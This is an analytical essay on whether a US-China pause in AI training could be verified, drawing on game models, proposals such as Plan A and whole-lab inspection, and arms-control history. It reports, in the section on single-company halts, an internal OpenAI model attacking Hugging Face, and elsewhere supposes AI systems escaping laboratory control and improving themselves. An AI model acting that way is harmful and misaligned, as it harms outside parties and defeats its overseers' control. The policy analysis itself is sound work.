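Gan describes his inputs as illustrative and says that the values he gives to survival and to control of AI are not based on evidence. The cost of 27 is also an assumption, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The result that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from letting computing power grow while the models stay the same, and it holds in every variation he tries.

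The dates depend heavily on how far apart the rivals are. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin. The United States and China would therefore need to know their relative positions accurately to use such a calculation, but each would have reasons to conceal its own.

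In the model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating gives inspectors only a 32 percent chance of discovering it in time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing. Countries that believed a single successful breakout could be catastrophic, as MIRI's researchers do, would want a much higher chance of detection than Gan's condition requires.

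However, Gan may exaggerate what the follower gains by cheating. He assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In his simulation, even if the leader waits the full 36 months, it restarts with more computing power and is still the first to develop AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Cheating would therefore not win the follower that race, and would help only if the follower could use a temporary lead, perhaps for a military or cyber attack.

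The model also leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspectors might learn. Gan counts the cost of monitoring in resources, but the Soviet Union's main objection to inspectors was that they would spy. A government with the same fear about its data centres might reject monitoring it could easily afford. Even when all of Gan's conditions hold, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

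Gan does not compare a pause that begins before verification is ready with one that waits for it. The two countries in his model can buy any amount of monitoring from the first day, whereas real governments might have to wait years for some of the equipment. One variation of the model does produce an earliest date for an agreement, but because of the danger of racing, not a lack of equipment. This variation uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At those risks, the leading country would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than start racing again. Its threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the two countries can then support the agreement only until month 10.4.

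## Whether an AI pause should wait until it can be verified

Some of the equipment for checking an AI pause could take years to build, and developers will keep training more capable models in the meantime. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants a verification system to exist before it slows down. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes a deal between the United States and China that would tighten over several years. Two researchers at the Center for AI Safety think human inspectors could check a slowdown without new technology. The campaign group PauseAI wants countries to pause immediately.

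### Anthropic's case for verifying first

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's position in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software, and warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. They thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing AI development, and expected that Anthropic would slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner".

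Favaro and Clark mainly worry that a slowdown without verification would let the least cautious developers catch up. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and to confirm that the others had stopped. They expect confirming that to be harder than checking missiles. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many legitimate uses, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

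Favaro and Clark cite the INF Treaty as evidence that governments can verify complex technologies, but say that such systems took decades to build and that AI developers do not have decades. The treaty is more encouraging than this suggests, because political disagreement took up most of those decades. Once Mikhail Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection in October 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union needed only 21 months to agree on the rules, train inspectors and send them to missile sites. At Votkinsk, the inspectors measured railcars for well over a year before their X-ray scanner worked. Governments might be able to start an AI pause with similarly crude checks and improve them later.

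Anthropic also has an interest in this order. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes the company as one of the fastest-moving in AI, and Anthropic's offer does not require it to slow down until someone has built the verification system. The offer would be more credible if Anthropic specified the standard of verification it would accept. Otherwise, even if it made the offer sincerely, it could always decide that the checks were not good enough.

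### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter.

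The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, so people who disagree about a pause could sign the same letter. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI development, but that it would be negligent not to plan how to do it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Even if the tools for a slowdown existed, the two might still disagree about using them.

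The signatures are better evidence of concern among senior staff than of a consensus in the industry. According to a count that thezvi quotes, 9.8 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI, and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had signed by the evening of 28 July. Many employees do no research and may never have considered the question, so the low percentages do not show that the rest were opposed.

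Nate Soares of MIRI, which drafted the treaty with the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit, criticised the letter as too mild. The signatories wanted time to "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight", but Soares thinks neither would help against machines that can improve themselves. MIRI's draft would start the ban on large training runs up to four months before governments had to finish declaring their chips. If Soares is right about the danger, four months without full verification is a small risk compared with several more years of training.

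### What waiting would cost

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much AI systems could improve while governments wait for verification. Favaro and Clark report that the length of task an AI system can reliably complete, measured by how long it takes a person, doubles about every four months. If a system can now complete tasks of $L$ hours, then after $n$ years it could complete tasks of

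$$L \times 2^{3n} \text{ hours}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person about 12 hours. If that length kept doubling every four months, it would reach 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks, after two years and 6,144 hours, or about three years of full-time work, after three. Three years is also the low end of the estimate for developing secure chip features and fitting them to existing chips. A pause that waited for those features might begin only when AI systems could do projects that now take a skilled person several years.

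This calculation extends a short trend a long way. Favaro and Clark accept that the trend could flatten, though they think this unlikely. If it did, a pause would also be less urgent, so waiting for verification would do the most harm in the cases where a pause would matter most.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario for a phased agreement. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040; in the scenario, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

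In one scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that bans runaway AI self-improvement. Companies continue to improve their models more slowly and under inspection until, in the mid-2030s, AI systems can do any job better than the best human experts. The two countries then pause further progress until 2040 while researchers work on keeping more powerful systems under control. The pause can continue indefinitely if they have not solved that problem by then. Inspectors would have about six years of experience before the full pause began.

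Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, explained its principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The first is to buy time. The second is to make AI research completely transparent, so that companies publish how they train their models and outsiders can see dangerous practices. The third is to let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the most powerful systems. The fourth is to make the progress reversible if the deal collapses.

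A deal would need to be reversible because of the growth in computing power that Li Gan's model also describes. Kokotajlo thinks that by the time a deal broke down, the world might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began. If all those chips worked together efficiently, a training run that once took 100 days would take ten days or one. He therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal, which would return the race to roughly its earlier speed. That would remove much of the advantage of cheating late, although researchers would keep what they had learned in the meantime.

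The group considers this verifiable because about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every country could check the results. A secret project using smuggled chips might exist, but the group expects it to fall behind the open ones.

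Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. He still prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. The group also discusses a much longer and more complete pause, which Kokotajlo told one critic might be the better plan.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed the employees' letter with tentative proposals for domestic rules. One idea it lists is to make companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research. Kokotajlo argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones.

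This domestic step would begin a partial halt before any check on China. Favaro and Clark would object that it changes who leads. Both arguments can be right, depending on how long the United States slows down. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. On those assumptions, the United States could slow down for several months while negotiating inspections and still be ahead, but it would lose its lead if the talks lasted for years.

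### Objections to Plan A

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for describing how governments would see each other's AI work but not how they would settle disagreements about it. At one point in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to learn new skills while in use. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban in both countries.

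This gap matters more in a phased agreement than in a single ban, because someone has to decide when AI has reached the level at which the pause begins, and later whether it is safe to continue. In 1961 the American and Soviet governments had at least proposed a formal review between stages. One Plan A author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly accept a better proposal. He argued that transparency would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. That is plausible, but a government is less likely to expose its data centres to destruction if it does not know how the other side will judge whether it has broken the rules.

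Another problem with threatening to destroy data centres is that a government might do it by mistake. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, and both sides know what a launch looks like. There is no equally clear sign that a country has started a dangerous AI project, so a government's experts could misread ambiguous evidence. A government might also attack for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If its economy depended less on AI chips than the other country's, it could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' data centres.

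The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. Plan A assumes that by 2029 Chinese leaders will see they are falling behind and fear American dominance. The critic puts the American lead in AI at about eight months, but notes that China leads in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and many other technologies. The Chinese government might not believe eight months could decide everything. The Plan A author accepted that this would weaken China's reason to sign a deal, but thought it would give the United States more reason to want one.

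A simple freeze would probably appeal to China even less. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected a freeze that would have kept it behind the United States. Plan A avoids this objection by letting other countries catch up, but the United States has to give up most of its lead, which makes the deal fairer to China but harder to win support for in Washington.

Privacy is a further objection. Under Plan A, governments could use optical taps to see what passes through AI data centres, including people's questions and the answers. The plan allows some services that keep no record of this material, but limits them to the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Services could use the equivalent of another 100 million chips with partial protection, and 100 billion with none. If the world reached all three limits, only about one-millionth of its computing power would have full protection. Plan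 A's author said the plan would still work with a much larger protected share. A larger share would help, but nothing in the plan would force a government to honour it.

Some readers think Plan A relies too much on data centres. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers might publish a method so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware. This reader would restrict what researchers can tell each other, whereas Plan A would make their work public. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if they had enough political support. Another reader preferred to keep the supply of chips low, and thought heavy restrictions alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The economy would grow less than under Plan A, but there would be fewer new data centres to destroy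 if the agreement failed.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments do not need to wait for secure chips. Some sceptics expect China to cheat by faking records of what its chips are doing, extracting the chips' secret keys or even using lasers to change the data inside them. These attacks matter if inspectors rely mainly on the chips, but Choussat and Khoja would also send people into the companies.

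Under their proposal, which they call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. They could also question employees and examine the hardware. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, which means much of the monitoring system is already in place. Inspectors could use AI programs to search the records for signs of a violation.

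This access would let governments enforce more detailed rules than a limit on FLOP. Inspectors could find the projects using the most computing power and check whether their purpose was to improve AI. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and keep agents from starting training runs. They could also examine the data used in post-training and allow work on medicine or safety while forbidding work on other skills.

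Choussat and Khoja still want better technology, but they think inspectors could sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers developed it. In effect, they would keep the verification-first order but make the wait much shorter.

The main difficulty is secrecy. Choussat and Khoja say that inspection would do companies little harm because their secrets already leak through departing employees, publications, spies and cyberattacks. But inspectors with access to all of a company's code would probably learn more than spies do, and faster. The American government still acts as if its companies have secrets to protect. Its officials had the same worry in 1964 about letting inspectors tour the closed reactor at Savannah River.

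Sharing secrets could also make cheating easier. If Chinese inspectors learned the best American methods, a secret Chinese project could start closer to the American level, and the United States would have less time to respond. In the discussion of Plan A, one reader similarly argued that if researchers in a jointly inspected laboratory discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and either might use it in secret.

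Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal with the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads for more than two decades. Those inspectors had much narrower rights. At Votkinsk they could not enter the factory, and at other sites they could see only what the treaty allowed. Both countries also had long experience with the weapons. Whole-lab inspection would ask each government to open its most valuable research to its main rival, including research its armed forces might use.

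To look for hidden laboratories, the two countries would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then check satellite images and electricity use. Like other methods of counting chips, this is weaker for older and smaller groups of them. The proposal therefore works best for known companies, which now run the largest projects. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refused or expelled inspectors, the other could impose export controls or sabotage its training runs. Sabotage might slow a rival, but it could also provoke retaliation, one of the dangers they want a slowdown to prevent.

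### Halting before any checks exist

PauseAI (2024) wants countries to act without waiting for one another. Its October proposal says that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 right now. The pause would cover models with more than $10^{12}$ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and any others that developers expect to exceed GPT-4.

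But PauseAI does not expect one country to stop for long while others continue. It also wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations, and an agency like the IAEA to approve large training runs. PauseAI lists several possible checks, including tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. It would therefore have individual countries halt first, with verification to follow under a global agreement.

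A treaty that every country had to sign could take a very long time, since even the five powers of the Washington Naval Treaty needed 18 months to ratify it. An American pause that depended on universal membership to last would probably end before every country had joined. An agreement between the United States and China would be much faster, and other countries with large data centres could join later.

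The Future of Life Institute's open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence had more than 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. A short public statement like this can show support for a halt, but governments would still have to decide whether to begin before they could check each other's compliance.

Some arguments for halting individual companies have nothing to do with China. Thezvi opposed forcing all AI companies to slow down before July 2026, because he thought it was premature and the available tools were poor, but he supported making a company pause its most advanced training if it could not pass safety tests. A government can enforce such a rule on its own territory, and the pause ends when the company passes.

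### Halts by single companies

There were several partial halts in the summer of 2026. In July an internal OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which strengthened the case for stopping to fix a known problem. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in a podcast by the end of that month that the company had at least partly stopped to deal with it. This was a moratorium, since OpenAI could decide for itself what to stop and when to start again.

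The US government caused two other halts. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models.

These restrictions applied to the use of finished models, which is much easier to check than training. Any customer can tell whether a model is available, but outsiders usually need to see a company's computers or records to tell whether it is training the next one. A government that stops a release may therefore delay public access while the company continues the training that an international pause would forbid.

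Competition also limits how long a company will stop on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found growing agreement among AI developers that they might soon need to slow down, but also that no laboratory could risk doing so alone. Favaro and Clark agree that one company could pause immediately, but think this would do little beyond changing which company leads. That is too pessimistic about short halts with a specific purpose, because a company that stops for a few weeks to repair its security can make its own systems safer whether or not its rivals stop.

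### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

The leaders of the two governments met three times between May and November 2026. The governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI (the Trump administration calls it "super intelligence") but announced no limit on training.

| Date | Event | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Leaders' meeting in Beijing | Plans for a safety protocol |
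| September | Leaders' meeting in Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents |
| 16 November | New American export rules | Tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad |
| 19 November | Leaders' meeting in Shenzhen | According to the Americans, agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The American objection to a pause is that the country could lose its lead. President Donald Trump has said that beating China matters most in AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails for the same reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries could discuss AI safety because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In November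 he called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Bessent's argument gives the United States a reason to talk but also a reason to keep training. If American safety depends on staying ahead, a pause that let China catch up would look dangerous even with perfect inspections. Plan A would require an American government to give up this view, because letting others catch up is one of the plan's aims.

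Chinese leaders have expressed more general support for controlling AI. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the reported remarks, he did not propose a halt. A government can support human control of AI while training ever more powerful models, so his remarks are weak evidence about whether China would accept a pause.

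In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Shared tests could eventually help governments agree on which models a pause should cover, but they would not reveal whether a company was secretly training one.

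The incident channel is even further from verification, because at best it would pass on only what a government chose to report. In September it was unclear what kind of event would require a warning. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel could still be useful in an emergency, for example if an AI system escaped from one country's laboratory and attacked computers in the other.

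The agreement on military AI has no announced means of verification either. Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) as a promise that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Outsiders could rarely confirm this, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a program ordered the launch. But both governments have their own reasons to control their weapons, so the promise may hold without inspectors. Neither has a comparable reason to stop training AI if it thinks the other will continue.

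Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but chips remained a source of friction. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November export rules, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described AI and chip controls as much harder to settle than farm trade. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, because China was trying to develop its own. He thought its chip makers were probably many years behind. If so, the restrictions will limit how much computing power China can add before any pause. But inspectors could not trace Chinese-made chips through Nvidia's sales records, so the more of them China had, the more a later count would depend on its own declaration.

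## What the cases have in common, and whether it carries over to AI

The table compares the weapons cases. "Ahead" refers to the weapons or activity under negotiation at the time.

| Case | Halt began | Checking began | Reductions ended | Who was ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | At once, from outside | Due February 1925 | United States, in ships being built | Battleship race ended; cruiser building grew |
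| Atomic disarmament plans, 1946 to 1957 | Never | Never | Never | United States | No agreement |
| Nuclear test moratorium | November 1958 | At once, from outside | None planned | United States, narrowly | Soviet tests resumed in 1961 |
| Fissile material for weapons | 1964 (American uranium) to 1994 (Russian plutonium) | Partial monitoring agreed in 1997 | None required | United States in 1964 | Halts mostly lasted; no treaty |
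| Nuclear freeze | Never | Never | Never | Disputed | Reductions under START instead |
| INF Treaty | June 1988 | July 1988 | By June 1991 | Soviet Union | Missiles destroyed; treaty lapsed in 2019 |
| American and Soviet chemical weapons | 1987 (Soviet), 1990 (American) | From 1997 | 2017 (Russia), 2023 (United States) | Soviet Union | Declared stocks destroyed |
| Syrian chemical weapons | October 2013 | October 2013 | January 2016 | No rival party | Declared stock destroyed; attacks continued |
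| North Korean plutonium | November 1994 | November 1994, at known sites | Never | United States | Collapsed in 2002 |
| Iranian enrichment | January 2014 | January 2014 | January 2016 | United States | United States left in 2018 |

How soon inspection began did not determine how long these halts lasted. Inspectors were at the known sites in North Korea and Iran almost from the first day, and neither arrangement lasted ten years. The United States stopped producing chemical weapons about seven years before international inspectors could check, and that halt held.

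Most of the halts that failed ended in public. The Soviet Union announced its new tests, and the United States announced its withdrawal from the Iran agreement. North Korea expelled its inspectors openly, although the United States had already accused it of secret enrichment. Inspectors can't stop a government from openly leaving an agreement, though they may catch a secret violation.

Ten cases are too few to separate one cause from another. Governments also tended to halt without inspectors when they expected cheating to do little harm, so these cases probably make uninspected halts look safer than they would be where cheating could do more harm.

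Schelling and Halperin define arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. This definition helps to explain why any of these halts lasted, because it does not require the parties to trust each other. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, argues that measures against surprise attack are part of a country's military policy, "not a renunciation of it". On this view, a government halts because halting serves its own defence, and it will resume when halting no longer does.

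A government might keep to a halt that nobody inspects if other states can see the activity from outside, if cheating would gain little compared with what both sides already have, if both sides already have as much as they need, or if a scheduled next step gives them a reason to wait.

### Whether outsiders can see the activity

Battleships are the best evidence that weapons that are easy to see can be limited without inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes the British Admiralty's view in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. The powers that limited battleships also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain did not want inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its military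 stocks had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to work out how much a state needs to see. In each period, a state that arms in secret has a chance $\lambda$ of succeeding. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side has a chance $\tau$ of detecting the attempt. The attempt costs $k$, and success is worth $G$ more to the cheat than being caught and punished. The agreement creates a total benefit $S$, which the two sides lose if it collapses. If the periods are short enough to ignore the discounting of future benefits, an agreement can hold when

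$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \geq \lambda G - k.$$

The left side is the benefit at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it, which includes the chance that arming succeeds, because success also reveals the cheating. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. Suppose $S$ is 10, $G$ is 50, $k$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 10 percent. The other side needs a one-in-three chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If $G$ falls to 25, a 6 percent chance is enough. If $G$ stays at 50 but secret arming is twice as likely to succeed, the other side needs a chance of about 88 percent.

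A state that can check compliance well enough with satellites and spies does not need inspectors. Otherwise it has to ask the other side for access, and its inspectors may learn things that would help it in a war. An agreement needs enough openness to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no amount of openness does both. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare.

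When President Eisenhower proposed open skies flights in 1955, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where the targets were, according to SIPRI. The flights were meant to reassure both sides, but they would also have provided that information. Iraq had a similar problem before the 2003 war. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to his fear that the inspectors would help the Americans overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.

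The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce this danger. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The two sides agreed on narrower access that still revealed enough to verify compliance.

The test moratorium is the strongest case against relying on visibility, because the Americans could see the Soviet explosions of 1961 but had missed the preparations for them.

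A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but its work is as ambiguous as that of a 1920s aircraft factory. Satellites can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to limit a technology's military uses but don't want to lose its valuable civilian ones. Switching off a whole data centre would be much easier to see from outside, but it would stop the civilian uses too.

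The closest AI equivalent of the naval holiday would therefore be a halt on building large data centres. Other countries could watch for new construction from the first day. Such a halt would not stop anyone from training models in existing data centres.

Inspectors inside the existing data centres could see more, but the security risk might be greater than it was with missiles. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safest where civilian firms own the sites and there are few other secrets nearby. AI companies are civilian firms, but their most valuable secrets are in the computers that inspectors would want to examine. Stolen model weights could also be used sooner than a stolen missile design, because they need only chips to run on rather than a factory and years of engineering.

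Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. Equipment that tests a model without revealing its weights would serve the same purpose. Both sides would have to trust the third party or the equipment, and establishing that trust may be as difficult as arranging the halt.

### How much a cheat would gain

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, argued in "Comprehensive Arms-Limitation Systems" (*Daedalus*, special issue *Arms Control*, 1960) that deeper reductions need more inspection. A few hidden weapons matter more as arsenals shrink. Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's model, holding a technically advanced state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero. At zero, according to the Stimson Center (1997), no inspection system could confirm that every state had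 complied, so governments would have to decide whether they could accept the remaining risk.

Russia's uranium stock fits Wiesner's argument well. A year of secret production at the old Soviet rate would have added only about 5 percent to the stock, so other governments could tolerate weak checks. But in Syria, the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun probably needed only a small hidden share of the original stock. The size of a stock is a poor guide to how much checking is needed when a cheat wants to use the weapons on civilians rather than defeat another army.

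Wiesner's argument implies that a pause in AI training would need extensive inspection from the start, even though it would not reduce anything that already exists. The pause would set the limit on more powerful models at zero, because nobody has them yet. A single violation would also matter more than a single hidden missile, because the violator could copy the new model onto every chip it owned.

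Even a few months of cheating could bring a large gain. At the rate of progress Anthropic reported, a secret project could in eight months produce a model that completes tasks four times as long as its rival's model can. A real secret project would probably be slower, since it would have fewer chips and could learn less from other developers during a pause.

It is much less certain that a lead of this size would be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and still could not make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. An AI lead would be more dangerous if the better model could speed up the next round of research, because the lead might then keep growing. People who expect this have good reason to fear even a short unverified interval, while those who expect AI to spread and improve more gradually can accept a longer one.

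If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a cheat can also do more as the pause goes on. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a month of secret training two years into the pause could use 16 times as much computing power as a month at the start, although research would go only four times as fast. A limit on making new chips would make AI more like a closed missile plant, whose capacity stays the same. Such a limit is probably more important to a long pause than any single method of inspection.

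### Whether both sides already have enough

The American halt in chemical weapons production lasted mainly because the armed forces had little use for more of these weapons. This is better evidence than the battleship case that a surplus helps a halt last, because chemical production is much harder to see from outside than battleship building.

The nuclear freeze debate shows that a surplus of weapons is not always enough to make a country stop building more. Both superpowers kept building despite their huge arsenals because each judged its own against particular threats, such as the other side's ability to destroy missiles in their silos, and so could still believe it lacked the right weapons.

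Neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks it has enough AI. American officials treat their lead as a source of safety, and China is trying to build its own chip industry. A pause would let people go on using existing models, which might be enough for many businesses, but a government that compares itself with a rival will not be satisfied just because its current models are useful.

A government might instead stop training because it feared losing control of its own next AI model. No weapons halt relied on this motive, because governments expected to control the weapons they built. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a fear would reduce the gain from cheating, $G$. If a government thought that a more powerful AI would probably escape its control, it would gain nothing by cheating, and even a weakly verified halt could last.

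This is the best argument for halting AI training before inspections are ready. But it depends on both governments holding the same belief, which inspectors can't check. A new leader might dismiss the danger. Safety research during the pause could also persuade one government that it had solved the problem and could cheat safely.

### What would follow the halt

The INF Treaty's fixed dates for destroying missiles gave both governments a reason to accept the halt. The Agreed Framework was weaker in this respect because it set no fixed date for North Korea to account for its old plutonium.

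A dated next step is neither necessary nor sufficient for a halt to last. Most halts in producing fissile material for weapons have lasted for decades, although the Conference on Disarmament never negotiated the treaty that was supposed to follow. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a very detailed timetable but failed when the United States left.

It is hard to say what the next step would be for AI. Under the Washington treaty, the powers scrapped half-built ships, so they could not finish them later. AI developers save the state of a training run at regular intervals, so they can stop it and later continue from the last saved point. A paused run may become outdated if researchers find better methods, but it does not physically deteriorate.

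Destroying finished models would be even harder to verify than destroying warheads, because a company could easily copy a model before deleting it in front of inspectors.

Removing chips is the nearest equivalent to reducing a weapons stock. Inspectors could count the chips and watch workers destroy them. A country that gave up half its chips would need about twice as long for the same training run, which would give its rival more time to respond. The country would also lose half its computing power for medicine, science and ordinary business. Governments scrapped old battleships and nerve gas partly because these weapons were expensive to keep and of little use, but governments would have no such reason to give up working AI chips.

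Governments could set deadlines for verification instead of for reductions. They could fix dates for declaring chips, admitting inspectors and installing monitoring devices, and let the halt lapse if those dates were missed. That would put pressure on a government that was delaying inspection because it liked the halt, but it would give a government that wanted to resume training a reason to delay. The Levitas amendment would have given the same incentive to a government that wanted the freeze to end.

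### The case for learning from nuclear inspections

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) made an early and cautiously optimistic case for the comparison. Baker did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He lists the likely objections to inspecting AI, such as spying, cost and the lack of legal powers, and for each one looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame it.

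Secrecy is the most important problem the cases have in common. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Under New START, soft covers over the front ends of missiles let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their power industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the nuclear-weapon states volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. The United States and China could make a similar exchange for data centres.

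Baker concludes that two preparations would reduce the difficulty of AI verification to about that of some nuclear verification that succeeded. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand later.

The second recommendation has good historical support. International inspections of nuclear energy began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's declared plants. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker also describes how IAEA inspectors in Iraq visited declared buildings while a secret weapons programme operated in neighbouring ones. After the 1991 war exposed the programme, the IAEA quickly began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples.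 Changes that each country had to ratify took years longer.

Governments can also build a verification system before they have a binding halt. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but its network of sensors is working and has detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The verification budget was roughly $100 million in 2020. A similar system for AI could start by recording the location of large groups of chips while governments debated whether to pause.

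Early preparation matters because the political opportunity may be brief. According to a New Books Network summary of her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible between rivals. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspectors is consistent with this. Governments can have a tested inspection system ready for such a change, even though they can't choose when it comes.

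### The case against the comparison

Baker's comparison works better for chips than for models. Like nuclear material, chips can be counted by inspectors, and a large project needs many of them. They are even easier to trace at the source, because the companies that make advanced chips are fewer than the countries that mine and process uranium. But enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that inspectors can find years later, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. If a developer moved a secretly trained model elsewhere and erased the records, an inspector might find nothing unusual about the chips.

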